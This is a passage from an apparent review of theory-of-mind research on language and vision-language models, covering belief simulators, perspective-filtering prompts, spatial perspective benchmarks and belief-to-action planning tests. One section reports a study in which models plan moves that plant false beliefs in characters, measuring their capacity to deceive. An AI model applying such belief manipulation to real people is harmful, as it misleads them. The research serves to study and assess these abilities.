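Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi (2025) did run it, with a diamond in place of the chocolate, in *BeliefNest*, a simulator built in the video game Minecraft. One region of the game represents the real world. For each agent, the program can build another region that shows the world as that agent believes it to be. Inside that region, it can build further regions for what the agent thinks others believe.

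For example, suppose a wall divides a room so that one agent sees a red and a green block, while another sees a blue and a green block. The first agent's world contains the red and green blocks. The first agent doesn't know the blue block exists, and it knows the second agent can't see the red one, so the world it attributes to the second agent contains only the green block.

At each moment, the program works out what an agent can see from its position, updates those things in the agent's world, and leaves everything else unchanged. An outdated belief therefore persists until the agent sees something that corrects it. The same rule applies at every level. To update an observer's model of Sally's beliefs, the program works out what she could see in the *observer's* version of the world.

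A belief world can follow events in the world above it or run on its own. If it runs on its own, an agent can try out actions there without changing the real world. The program can also save a moment and return to it, letting an agent explore several possible futures from the same starting point. Keeping the worlds in separate regions quarantines imagined events from real ones, so moving a diamond in an imagined world leaves the real diamond where it is.

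Each belief world in BeliefNest has the same physics, the same rule for what an agent can see and the same set of possible actions as the real world, and differs only in its contents. To choose an action, the program describes a belief world in text and prompts a language model, GPT-4o from OpenAI in the experiments, to write code that controls the agent.

In the diamond test, Sally puts a diamond in the left-hand box and walks away, and Anne moves it to the right-hand box. An observer in the room always sees Anne move it. Sagara and colleagues varied where Sally went and whether the observer could see her there.

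| Could Sally see Anne move the diamond? | Could the observer see where Sally was? | Box where the observer thinks Sally believes the diamond is | Box that the simulated Sally opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Left | Left |
| Yes | Yes | Right | Right |
| Yes | No | Left | Left |

The third case is the most informative. The observer's prediction is wrong, because Sally knows that the diamond is on the right, but it is reasonable given what the observer has seen. A program that looked up Sally's real belief would have answered "right", so the answer "left" shows that BeliefNest used the observer's evidence.

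It also shows a drawback of storing one definite world for each agent. The observer doesn't know where Sally went, and a careful observer would be unsure whether she saw the move. Like the PCM robots, BeliefNest can't record that she might have seen it, so without evidence that she did, it assumes she didn't.

GPT-4o did not have to infer Sally's belief, because the rule that determined what entered her world had already fixed it. The model received a description of that world, which listed a diamond in the left-hand box and nothing in the right-hand one, and then the task of getting a diamond from a chest. It only had to send Sally to the box listed as holding the diamond. Sagara and colleagues report one outcome for each case and give no success rates.

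A second test added another level of belief. An ice cream seller tells John and Mary that he will stay at place A, and Mary goes home. He then tells John that he is moving to place B. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too, but John doesn't find out. The question is where John thinks Mary will go to find the seller. The right answer is A, because as far as John knows, Mary still believes the seller is there.

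Sagara and colleagues report that the simulated Mary went to B. They call this the expected result because John did not know about the second meeting, but by that reasoning Mary should have gone to A. Either they wrote down the wrong letter or the program failed the test, so the result is not evidence that BeliefNest can handle beliefs at this depth.

Adding a level of nesting takes much less work in BeliefNest than in a planner that tracks every possible combination of beliefs. A complete set for four agents, nested three deep, would have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 worlds. The program builds only the worlds it needs, and the ice cream question needs four: the real world, the observer's, John's within the observer's, and Mary's within John's. The number stays small because each world contains a single state of affairs instead of a range of possibilities.

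In both tests, the observer predicts what someone else will do but has no goal of its own that depends on the prediction. By contrast, the PCM subject had to decide whether to approach a cube, and Pitliya's red agent had to choose a route. BeliefNest could support such decisions, since an agent could try several plans in saved copies of another agent's world and compare the results. Sagara and colleagues leave it to the simulator's users to decide how to choose among those plans.

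## Perspective-taking in language and vision-language models

In the BeliefNest test, GPT-4o received a description of the world as Sally believed it to be. A language model can also write such a description itself. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, a prompting method based on simulation theory. The model first reduces a story to the events that one character knows about, then answers a question about that character from the reduced story alone.

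### A story with the swap left out

Suppose a woman fills a cup with whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man replaces the milk with oat milk. She then adds cinnamon, which he doesn't see, and both of them watch a customer take the drink. What kind of latte does the woman believe the customer got?

A model that reads the whole story may answer "oat milk with cinnamon", which is what the cup contains. With SimToM, the first prompt gives the model the story and asks which events the woman knows about. A correct reply lists the whole milk, the cinnamon and the customer taking the drink. The second prompt contains only this list and the original question. It omits the swap, so the model is likely to answer "whole milk with cinnamon". The same two steps for the man should give oat milk without cinnamon.

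The second step resembles simulation, because the model answers questions in its ordinary way, from inputs that fit the woman's situation. To produce those inputs, the first step has to leave out the swap. This requires the model to apply the principle that people usually don't know about events they didn't see, which Saxe would call a piece of theory. The first step seems to be the harder one. When Wilf and colleagues gave models reduced stories that people had prepared, the models came close to solving both benchmarks in the study.

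The benchmarks were ToMi, a set of short Sally-Anne stories built from templates, and BigToM, which has more natural stories. These were the scores on false-belief questions in 2023:

| Model and benchmark | Question alone | Asked to reason step by step | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ToMi | 26% | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-4, BigToM | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5, ToMi | 67% | 34% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5, BigToM | 41% | 56% | 71% |
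| Llama 2 13B, ToMi | 39% | 17% | 36% |
| Llama 2 13B, BigToM | 41% | 52% | 62% |

Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. A model could score lower by declining to answer or by regularly giving the object's real location. GPT-4 had little room to improve on BigToM, perhaps because the benchmark's creators had used GPT-4 to write it. GPT-3.5 improved much less when both steps were in one prompt than when they were in two, which suggests that it mattered to remove the swap from the text the model used to answer.

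### When the filter removes the wrong thing

*PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) examines what models remove when they filter a story down to what a character knows. In one story, Liam is in the front yard with a radish in a crate. He leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. GPT-3.5 reduced this to Liam coming in and going out. With no radish left in the story, it answered that Liam would look in the bottle. Jeon and Lee checked 50 false-belief questions and found that the filter kept something the character didn't know in 18% of them and deleted something the character did know in 30%.

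Their alternative keeps the full story and has the model write down what the character does and doesn't know, for instance that Liam doesn't know Owen moved the radish. The two error rates fell to 2% and 6%. On FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people leave and rejoin, GPT-4o's accuracy on false beliefs was 80% with SimToM and 92% with this method. The method works much like the "ignore" mark in Short and Riggs's account of the beads, because the fact stays available but has a label that should stop the model from using it.

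Newer models hardly need either kind of help with simple stories. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared step-by-step reasoning with SimToM on BigToM and on Hi-ToM, whose questions involve beliefs nested up to four levels deep.

| Model | BigToM, step by step | BigToM, SimToM | Hi-ToM, step by step | Hi-ToM, SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 99% | 78% | 90% |
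| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 98% | 92% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93% | 88% | 76% | 84% |

On BigToM, filtering either made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger drop for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy on beliefs was 89% without SimToM and 74% with it. A model that can already answer the question gains little from a filter, and the filter can remove a fact the model needs.

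SimToM raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on Hi-ToM's second-order questions from 60% to 89%, but it does not nest one person's beliefs inside another's. RecToM, which Lei and colleagues propose, does. To find out where Alice thinks Bob will look, it first constructs the events as Alice believes they happened, then works out what Bob could have observed in that version. BeliefNest nests its Minecraft worlds in the same way. With RecToM, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered every Hi-ToM question correctly, though GPT-5.4 used about eleven times as many tokens as it did when reasoning step by step.

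RecToM also stores where everything is after each event. When Lei and colleagues removed these locations and kept only a list of the events each character had observed, GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 93% and Gemma 4 from 99.5% to 88%. Such a list is not quite a record of what a character believes, because the model still has to work out which of the things the character saw the character now takes to be true.

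Filtering a story by what a character noticed is of little use for backward questions, which ask the model to infer a character's belief from their actions, because the model must also infer what the character noticed. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that small language models scored only 40–46.5% on BigToM's backward questions about false beliefs, though they were near the ceiling on its other questions.

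### Keeping a character's secret

Filtering is useful in games, where a language model speaks as a character who knows less than the model has read. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what the mechanics said. The model's input includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks, and the model should reply that the character couldn't understand.

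To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang wrote each scene twice with a different hidden object and place, and subtracted the rate at which replies named the other version's secret. Eleven open-weight models revealed secrets spoken in a language the character didn't know at a rate 67 percentage points above this baseline, and secrets the character couldn't hear at 72 points above it. Yet when Zhang asked separately whether the character had understood the foreign speech, ten of the eleven answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. These models could usually tell what the character had access to but failed to keep the rest out of the character's replies, which is a failure of quarantine.

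Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely revealed the secret. For the sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leakage was 26 points when it was given only the list of languages, and 3 points when Zhang let it reason for longer. A model that kept the secret in one format could still leak it in another. Leakage rose from 0 to 62 points for Gemma 4 31B when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data, and from 0 to 21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro when several features of the prompt changed together.

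Zhang also tried two kinds of filter. Asking a model to list what the character could perceive, and then to answer from the list, cut the leaks by about 65% on average. But the list was often wrong, and six of the models included speech the character had not heard in 39–93% of cases. With another prompted filter, Qwen3.8 removed too much, reducing a scene to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese. The reliable solution was to have the game's own program build the character's view and give the model nothing else, which brought leaks in the open-weight models to zero. BeliefNest also works this way.

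### Removing facts and rearranging them

The SimToM filter and the change of frame in a PCM agent are both called perspective-taking, but only the filter discards facts. A change of frame keeps them all, so the agent can always undo it. After filtering, someone who has only the woman's version of the latte story can't recover the detail about the oat milk.

That is why a filter can produce a false belief, unlike a change of frame. Once the filter removes the swap, nothing corrects the earlier statement about whole milk. In Gordon's terms, the filter decouples a fact, and the earlier part of the story provides the "as if" fact that replaces it. This works for beliefs that used to be true. If the woman had picked up the wrong carton and never noticed, deleting events would not be enough, and the model would have to add her mistaken belief to the story.

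But the filtered story doesn't indicate whether the cup is on the woman's left or right, or whether the coffee machine hides it from her. To answer those questions, the model has to rearrange what remains, and the benchmarks described so far don't test whether it can.

### A figure on the floor

*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a task that Surtees and colleagues used with people. Each image shows a room from above, with a person standing in it and a symbol such as a 6 or a 9 on the floor. At level 1, the model must report whether the person can see the symbol, or whether the symbol is in front of or behind them. At level 2, it must report how the symbol looks to the person, or whether it is on their left or right. In the hardest test, there are two symbols on the floor, and the model must report, for example, which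 one the person sees on their left.

The researchers rotated the figure through 360 degrees and measured the angle between its viewpoint and the viewer's. The models often couldn't tell which way the figure was facing, so the researchers added an arrow to show its line of sight.

| Model | Level 1, angle under 45° | Level 1, over 135° | Hardest level-2 test, under 45° | Hardest level-2 test, over 135° |
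|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 74% | 75% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 78% | 75% | 2% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 98% | 80% | 28% |
| o3 | 77% | 75% | 77% | 31% |

The level-1 columns cover the questions about whether the person could see the symbol. The steep fall in scores at level 2 suggests that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mostly reported the view from the camera. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and o3, oddly did worst at intermediate angles on some of the simpler level-2 questions. When o4-mini had to name the symbol as the person saw it, it scored 45% for the smallest angles, 28% and 32% for the intermediate ones, and 57% when the person was nearly opposite. For o3, the drop at intermediate angles was on questions about left and right.

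Prunty and colleagues infer that these models use a mirroring rule, swapping left and right and turning the 6 into a 9 when the person faces the viewer. The rule needs no rotation, and it fails when the person stands side-on. Adults, by contrast, answer accurately at every angle and only slow down as the angle grows. The models more closely resemble the four-year-olds in the photographer study, who also did worst at 90 degrees.

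A second task required models to apply level-1 judgements. A director on the far side of a set of shelves asks for an object, and some compartments have backs that hide their contents from the director. The model should ignore anything the director can't see. o3 chose correctly 97% of the time when hidden objects didn't matter, but only 37% of the time when a hidden object also fitted the description. A version of the task in text characters gave similar patterns, so difficulty interpreting images doesn't fully explain the errors.

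Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, found the same bias towards the camera's view in a much larger sample. They showed 103 models a card reading, for example, "81", with a toy monkey on the other side, and asked what the monkey sees. The models chose "18", the expected answer, in 9% of cases and the unrotated "81" in 76%. A subset of 24 models averaged 90% on recognizing that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, 26% on rotating the characters with no monkey involved, and 10% on the combined task. Models that were better at rotation did better on the combined task, but recognizing that the views differ made no measurable difference.

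The low scores call for some caution because Wang and colleagues' answer key doesn't match their description of the card. They describe it as upright, with the monkey facing its back, so the monkey would see the back of the card and not the digits rotated by 180 degrees. The answer key fits a card lying flat between the two viewers. Some models may therefore have lost marks because of the set-up and not their reasoning, although repeating the camera's view would be wrong whether the card is upright or flat.

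### SpatialToM

These spatial studies mostly used models that are now old. *SpatialToM*, from November 2026, tested recent ones on 1,172 questions set in a simulated household. A model sees the first-person view of one agent, who explores the rooms and observes a second agent. The benchmark has 14 tasks in three tiers: six on perception, five on cognition and three on action (guidance and coordination). The results below are from the first two tiers, with models answering directly.

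| Task | Gemini 4 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out the other agent's view of an object | 65% | 53% | 42% | 36% |
| Get left and right correct in the other's frame | 84% | 77% | 56% | 34% |
| Find the object the other never saw | 63% | 57% | 43% | 41% |
| Work out what the other has seen and remembers | 42% | 61% | 36% | 26% |
| Infer the other's beliefs from how it searches | 88% | 96% | 82% | 52% |
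| Work out what the other believes after an object moves | 43% | 23% | 20% | 10% |

The three perception tasks in the upper rows have four options each, so guessing would score 25%. The task in the last row has five options, so guessing would score 20%, which is about what GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored. In a pilot on 70 questions from all three tiers, people averaged 94%, compared with 71% for Gemini 4 and 61% for GPT-6 Astra. These people had helped create the benchmark, so people new to it would probably score lower.

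The second agent's stated policy is to take every target it finds, so a single rule is enough to infer its beliefs from its search. If it opens a refrigerator and leaves with nothing, it must believe that the refrigerator held no target.

The last task is a harder version of the cube swap. The second agent has seen two bottles, one on each of two desks. The first agent then moves one of them. If the second agent didn't see the bottle being picked up but saw it arrive somewhere else, it can't know which desk the bottle came from. The right answer is that the second agent is now uncertain about each desk, but models tend to name a definite place.

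To separate seeing from reasoning, the researchers replaced the videos with text that listed where every object was, where each agent stood and looked, and what each agent did. On a shared set of 280 questions, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 61% to 87%. Its average on the perception tasks rose from 67% to 93%, and it scored perfectly on left and right in the other agent's frame. The model can change frames very well when it has coordinates, which the PCM agents always had.

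The average for the cognition tasks rose too, but only from 56% to 74%. The model scored 45% on beliefs after a move, and recognized uncertainty in five of the fourteen cases that called for it. It erred the other way when deciding which of two toys the second agent was asking for, answering "unsure" to all 20 questions, although half had a definite answer that it could have worked out from distances and walking times. The text both added information and removed the need to interpret pictures, so the comparison can't show exactly how much each contributed.

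Keeping a written record of what each agent knows helped some models but not others. Running notes raised Gemini 4's score on beliefs after a move from 43% to 71%, while GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 23% to 21%. Some notes contained mistakes about who could see what, and the models carried these mistakes forward.

### Simulation, rules or remembered patterns

A model might predict where Sally will search by applying its own decision process to her beliefs, by using a rule about people who miss an event, or by completing a story pattern common in its training data. All three methods give the answer "basket". *OmniToM* (2026) points out that a model can answer a false-belief question correctly without representing the mental states that make the answer valid.

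Errors are more revealing, as they were in the debate about people. The mirroring pattern is evidence for a rule. Simulation theory predicts a different error, in which one's own knowledge affects predictions about someone else. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot looked for this error in models in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, the workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026).

The task comes from a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom. Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister moves it and then rearranges the room's four containers. The model gives the probability that Alice will look first in each one. In one condition, the model is told only that the violin is now in some other container. In another, it is told that the violin is in the red one, which now stands where the blue one used to be. Alice's belief is the same in both conditions, so any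 difference in the probabilities comes from what the model was told.

People who knew where the violin was rated a search there 11 percentage points more likely, and the effect was larger when its container was in a plausible place to look. GPT-5 showed no such effect and gave the blue container a probability of about 100% in every condition. GPT-4o-mini spread its estimates over the places where the violin might really be. GPT-4o did better when the prompt gave the location, the reverse of the human bias. When it was wrong in that condition, it predicted that Alice would return to the old position and ignore the container's colour.

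Yongsatianchot asks whether GPT-5 has a perfect theory of mind or merely lacks a human bias. The experiment can't settle this, because a simulator that kept its own knowledge completely separate from Alice's beliefs would show no bias, and neither would a system that just applied the rule that people look where they left things. 100% also may not be the better prediction. People gave the blue container only 59–71%, and some of that caution may be sensible, since a real Alice might walk to the familiar spot out of habit. Neither study observed where people in Alice's position look.

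Yongsatianchot then had the models predict how human participants would answer. GPT-5 predicted that they would assign 80–85% to the blue container, which was too high but in the right direction. Research findings, typically from the simpler test with two containers, appeared in 46–62% of its reasoning traces. This suggests that GPT-5 was recalling psychology research, at least on this question, which makes classic stories a poor way to find out what else a model can do.

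The leaks in Zhang's study look more like the human curse of knowledge, but they don't show that the models simulate the character either. Models leaked nearly as much when Zhang had them write the line as the scene's author instead of speaking as the character. Zhang suggests the models may be continuing a familiar kind of text, since fiction often tells the reader what a character failed to hear.

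A more direct test would change how a model itself chooses and see whether its predictions about others change too. Researchers could train a model to look for its own things by position instead of by colour, without training it on anyone else's searches, and then ask where Alice will look. The model should now predict that she will look in the red container if it reuses its own way of choosing, but still predict the blue one if it relies on a separate rule about people. A changed prediction would not be conclusive, because the training might have altered that rule as well. To rule that out, the researchers would have to examine the network's internals.

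## From naming another's belief to acting on it

A language model can work out what someone believes and still plan badly with that belief. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same scheduling stories and asked separately what each person believed and what plan would be best for someone with those beliefs. On 91 stories with five people each, Claude Opus 5.5 identified all 455 people's beliefs correctly but found the best plan for only 309 of them (67.9%).

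Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others think or will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own actions to them. In their simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B predicted that move correctly 97% of the time. Acting on its predictions would have left it 0.05 points a round short of perfect play, but it fell 0.97 short, about as much as a player choosing at random. *SimpleToM* (2024) looked for a similar gap in stories by asking models what a character knows, then asking them to predict the character's behavior and judge it.

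### Five calendars and one closed slot

In the scheduling stories, five people, A to E, have to fit five meetings into sixteen time slots. Each slot in a person's calendar is free, holds a commitment that can move for a stated penalty, or holds one that cannot move. Everyone starts by announcing their calendar to the group. Two people then learn that one of their movable commitments has become fixed. In the public version they tell everybody, and in the private version they tell only one other person. The model reads the whole story and writes one schedule for each person, which should have the lowest penalty given what that person believes.

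In one private story, the first meeting needs B, D and E. B has announced that the commitment in slot 8 can move at a cost of 1. B then learns that it cannot move, and tells only D.

| | A, C and E | B and D |
|---|---|---|
| What they believe about B's slot 8 | Movable at a cost of 1 | Fixed |
| Slot for the first meeting in a cheapest schedule | 8 | 4 |
| Total cost of that schedule | 14 | 15 |

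The other four meetings can stay where they are, and the story's second change, to C's calendar, does not affect these costs. A's schedule would fail in reality, but it is the right answer because A cannot know about slot 8.

Qwen3.5 27B put the first meeting in slot 8 for A, B, C and E. This was right for A, C and E but impossible for B, who knows the slot is closed. For D, it avoided slot 8 but found a schedule with a cost of 22 instead of 15. When Yin and colleagues asked the same model about beliefs in a separate request, it wrongly answered that A, C and E knew about the change, even though it had planned for them as if they didn't.

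| Model | Complete sets of beliefs right | Best schedules found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 11% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 81% |

The columns cover slightly different sets of stories and differ in difficulty. A complete set of beliefs has 80 calendar entries, and a single error makes the whole set wrong, even if it doesn't affect the meetings. This is how Qwen3.5 9B could find so many more good schedules than complete sets of beliefs. But scoring each entry separately would be too lenient. In the private stories, a program that assumed everyone's beliefs matched the real calendars would get 98.5% of the entries right, but only 20% of the complete sets.

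Claude's lower planning score could mean that it fails to use the beliefs it can report, or that it is poor at finding the lowest-cost schedule. To distinguish between these explanations, Yin and colleagues supplied the correct beliefs along with the story. On 335 schedules, Claude found the best one 232 times from the story alone, 259 times with the beliefs in words, and 283 times with the beliefs in symbols. The symbols therefore cut its failures by about half, from 103 to 52. With the beliefs in words, impossible or incomplete schedules fell from 65 to 33, but possible schedules that cost too much rose from 38 to 43. Knowing the constraints helped Claude respect them but did not make it better at minimizing cost. Gemini found all 335 best schedules in every condition.

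### When the truth gives the same plan

A high planning score on this test is also weak evidence that a model has used anyone's perspective. Yin and colleagues gave every person in the story the schedule that was best for the real calendars. For 466 of the 485 schedules in their main comparison (96.1%), this was also the best schedule according to that person's own beliefs. A planner that ignored everybody's beliefs and used only the real calendars would therefore have beaten every model except Gemini.

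This happens because the news in these stories only closes slots. Someone who misses the news thinks the closed slot is still open, which changes their best schedule only if using that slot would save money. That was true in just 19 of the 485 cases, and those 19 came from six scheduling tasks. Gemini found the best schedule in all 19, Qwen3.5 27B in 13, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol in 10 each, and the two smaller Qwen models in none. Gemini's result is the study's best evidence of planning from another person's perspective, though it rests on only six tasks.

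Claude missed the best schedule in 151 of the 485 cases, and only 9 of those were among the 19. In the other 142, the best real schedule would have counted as correct, so Claude cannot have failed merely by planning with the truth. It may have optimized badly or confused who knew what, as Qwen3.5 27B did with B.

When a test asks for a plan, it is not enough that the believed location *b* differs from the real location *w*, as Dennett requires, because different beliefs can lead to the same plan. Let P(b) be the set of plans that would be best if the belief were true, and P(w) the set that are best given the real location. A test item exposes a planner that ignores the belief only if P(b) and P(w) have no plan in common.

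The story about slot 8 passes this test for A. The cheapest schedule by A's beliefs is impossible in reality, and the cheapest real schedule costs A one unit too much. But a planner that ignored the news and used the original announcements would also be right about A, C and E, and wrong only about B and D. A good item therefore needs two people, or two versions of one story, with the same facts but different beliefs, so that no single plan is right for both. The model should pass only if it gets both right. It should also have to solve a version in which everyone knows everything, to check whether a failure on the main item is just a failure to optimize.

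Riemer and colleagues suggest measuring how well a whole task meets this requirement by using the best reply to one partner against another. The measure is how many points this reply falls short of the best reply to the new partner. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to "always rock" is paper. Paper falls short by nothing against rock, by one point a round against paper, where it ties instead of winning, and by two against scissors, where it loses instead of winning. The average is one point a round. A task where one reply is best against every partner would score zero.

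### Sending people where they think things are

In the calendar test, the model has to plan as A would, which differs from planning around A's mistake. The second half of the same study comes closer to testing the latter. The model coordinates two simulated people, Alice and Bob, who have to move objects around a house. It can assign a job, pass on a message or tell someone to explore. An assignment has to name the place where that person currently believes the object is, so if Bob is mistaken, the model must either correct him first or give the job to someone else.

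A simple script that worked from what each person believed completed 42 of 43 tasks, while one that worked from the objects' real locations completed only 13. Ignoring beliefs therefore does far more harm here than it did with the calendars. But a third script, which started by sending people to explore, completed 39, so a coordinator can complete most tasks while knowing little about what people believe if it lets them find things out for themselves.

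Qwen3.5 4B and 9B completed few tasks even when supplied with correct beliefs. With the beliefs, the 4B model correctly answered all 218 questions about where a person would go for an object, but completed only 8 of 40 tasks, compared with 5 without them. The 9B model answered 216 questions correctly and completed one task. In 35 of its 40 attempts, it never assigned a job and mostly sent people exploring. The 27B model completed 30 tasks with the beliefs and 22 without them. The three larger commercial models completed 37 to 40 tasks in both conditions.

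For the two smallest models, then, the main obstacle was deciding what to do next. Yin and colleagues ran each task once, gave the models different amounts of reasoning, and did not test the differences between them for statistical significance, so small gaps mean little.

### Private knowledge and scarce messages

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent in a simulated house private information and a limited number of messages. Most of the 300 tasks involve three agents, and each agent is barred from some of the rooms. A team passes the functional test if the objects end up where they should. Afterwards, in the literal test, each agent answers questions about what another agent knows.

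In one task, the first agent knows which kitchen cabinet a picture frame belongs on, but cannot enter the kitchen. It spends fifteen turns on other jobs before telling anyone. Meanwhile, the second agent guesses a different cabinet and directs the third to put the frame there. By the time the first agent's message arrives, it is too late to move the frame.

The benchmark has a standard half and a hard half. These are average scores for a single attempt:

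| Model | Standard: task completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: task completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39% | 28% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemini Flash | 43% | 28% | 4% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 3% | 44% |
| o3 | 13% | 34% | 5% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 5% | 6% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11% | 22% | 3% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 0% | 8% | 37% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasize that no model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts, although the models averaged 45% on the belief questions. The first measure is stricter than the second, but the gap is still large when both are scored the same way. On average, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks in a single attempt and answered 45% of the questions correctly. When success in all three attempts is required, they completed none of the hard tasks and answered between 2.5% and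 37.5% of the questions correctly.

On the standard tasks, however, the two Gemini models did better at acting than at answering belief questions. The hard tasks were likely to show the opposite, with better answers than actions, because the program that generated them learned mainly from examples of tasks that models had failed to complete. That process did not make the belief questions harder, and every model scored higher on them in the hard half than in the standard half. The questions also come at the end, when an agent may know things it did not know while acting.

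To rule out trouble with moving around or handling objects, Juneja and colleagues checked that agents could complete each task when all private information was public. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information. They also kept advice on how to coordinate out of the private information. When they relaxed this rule, the average success rate rose from 27% to 44%.

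These controls show that the models struggle to decide what to tell whom, but not whether they lose track of what their partners know or just set poor priorities. Juneja and colleagues attribute 37 of the 40 failures they examined to problems such as withheld information and wasted messages, but the agent with the cabinet might have known that nobody else had the information and still put its own jobs first. Giving agents a correct list of who knows what, while keeping the rest private, would help to separate these explanations. On *SpatialToM*, similar running notes helped one leading model but not another, though the models had to write the notes themselves.

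### Producing a belief on purpose

An agent that can plan around a false belief should also be able to cause one. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne task so that the model plays Anne. The model receives a list of goals, for example that Olivia believes the laptop is in the desk drawer, that the laptop is really in the filing cabinet, and that Olivia is in the conference room. It can achieve these by putting the laptop in the drawer while Olivia watches, sending her to the conference room, and then moving the laptop to the filing cabinet. The model can influence beliefs only by moving people and objects, not by persuading anyone through conversation, and the characters always go where it sends them.

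The study has 600 tasks set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Some combine up to three goals, and some require one character to have a belief about another's belief. In 440 tasks at least one belief has to be false, and in the other 160 all of them are true. Forty people did 15 tasks each, so every task had one human attempt. For comparison, the models also answered questions about a finished story in which the same goals had been met, and passed only if they got every question right.

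| | False beliefs: answering questions | False beliefs: acting | True beliefs: acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| People | Not tested | 55% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% | 86% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% | 88% |

As expected, three of the models answered questions well but acted much less well. GPT-5, released in August 2025, acted about as well as it answered, and on 74 tasks it produced the right beliefs after failing the matching questions. Language models therefore do not always show a gap between literal and functional theory of mind. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks presented in that form.

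People and models all did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, since deceiving people seems to be harder for models than informing them. But true-belief goals can be easy to meet. The two Haiku models did almost as well as people on them while failing nearly every false-belief goal. Because all the characters start in the same room, a model can often produce true beliefs by arranging things in front of everybody, without tracking who sees what, whereas to produce a false belief it has to hide something. The difference was 35 percentage points for people and only 8 for GPT-5, so any reassurance shrinks as models improve. The goals also came without motives, so the results have no bearing on when a model would choose to deceive someone.

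The human score depends partly on the interface. In a pilot, people did unexpectedly badly with text much like the models' version, so Slater and colleagues built a visual version in which participants drag people and objects between rooms. They also excluded anyone who could not solve two simple practice tasks. GPT-5's lead over people was therefore measured only against participants who passed this screening and used the visual version. But people's success rates varied less than GPT-5's from one setting to another.

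### Where the link between belief and action breaks

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons why a model might describe a belief correctly but fail to act on it. The model may lack the ability and arrive at its correct answers some other way. It may have the ability but use it only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. Or it may represent the belief but not use it when choosing an action. The second explanation fits the finding that prompting a model to think about its partner first can improve its play. It also fits the opposite mistake, in which a model reads a story that resembles the Sally-Anne task and attributes a false belief to a character who knows the truth.

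The third explanation can apply even when no other mind is involved. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a maze with no other agent. The model saw the whole map at every step and had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three failures they describe, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose to go that way.

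To measure this more generally, they estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and the value it placed on each position from the moves it made. The *belief-action gap* is then

R = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the chosen action)

with both values calculated from the model's own estimated beliefs. An agent that always does what its beliefs recommend has a gap of zero. The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 when it reasoned first. It was no smaller at steps where the estimated beliefs were all correct, at 0.51 and 0.29. The exact sizes are uncertain, because the estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. Still, if a model can ignore what it knows about a wall, its failure to use a rival's belief may be part of the same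 problem.

Yan and colleagues told eleven vision-language models, each with at most 15 billion parameters, which order of theory of mind to use in their two-box task. When the two agents compete, an informed agent at order 0 should approach the reward, which reveals its location, while one at order 1 should mislead its rival. The boxes are the same in both cases but the expected outcomes are opposite, so a model that always acts the same way can't get both right. The models did not reliably change their behaviour to match the order they were given.

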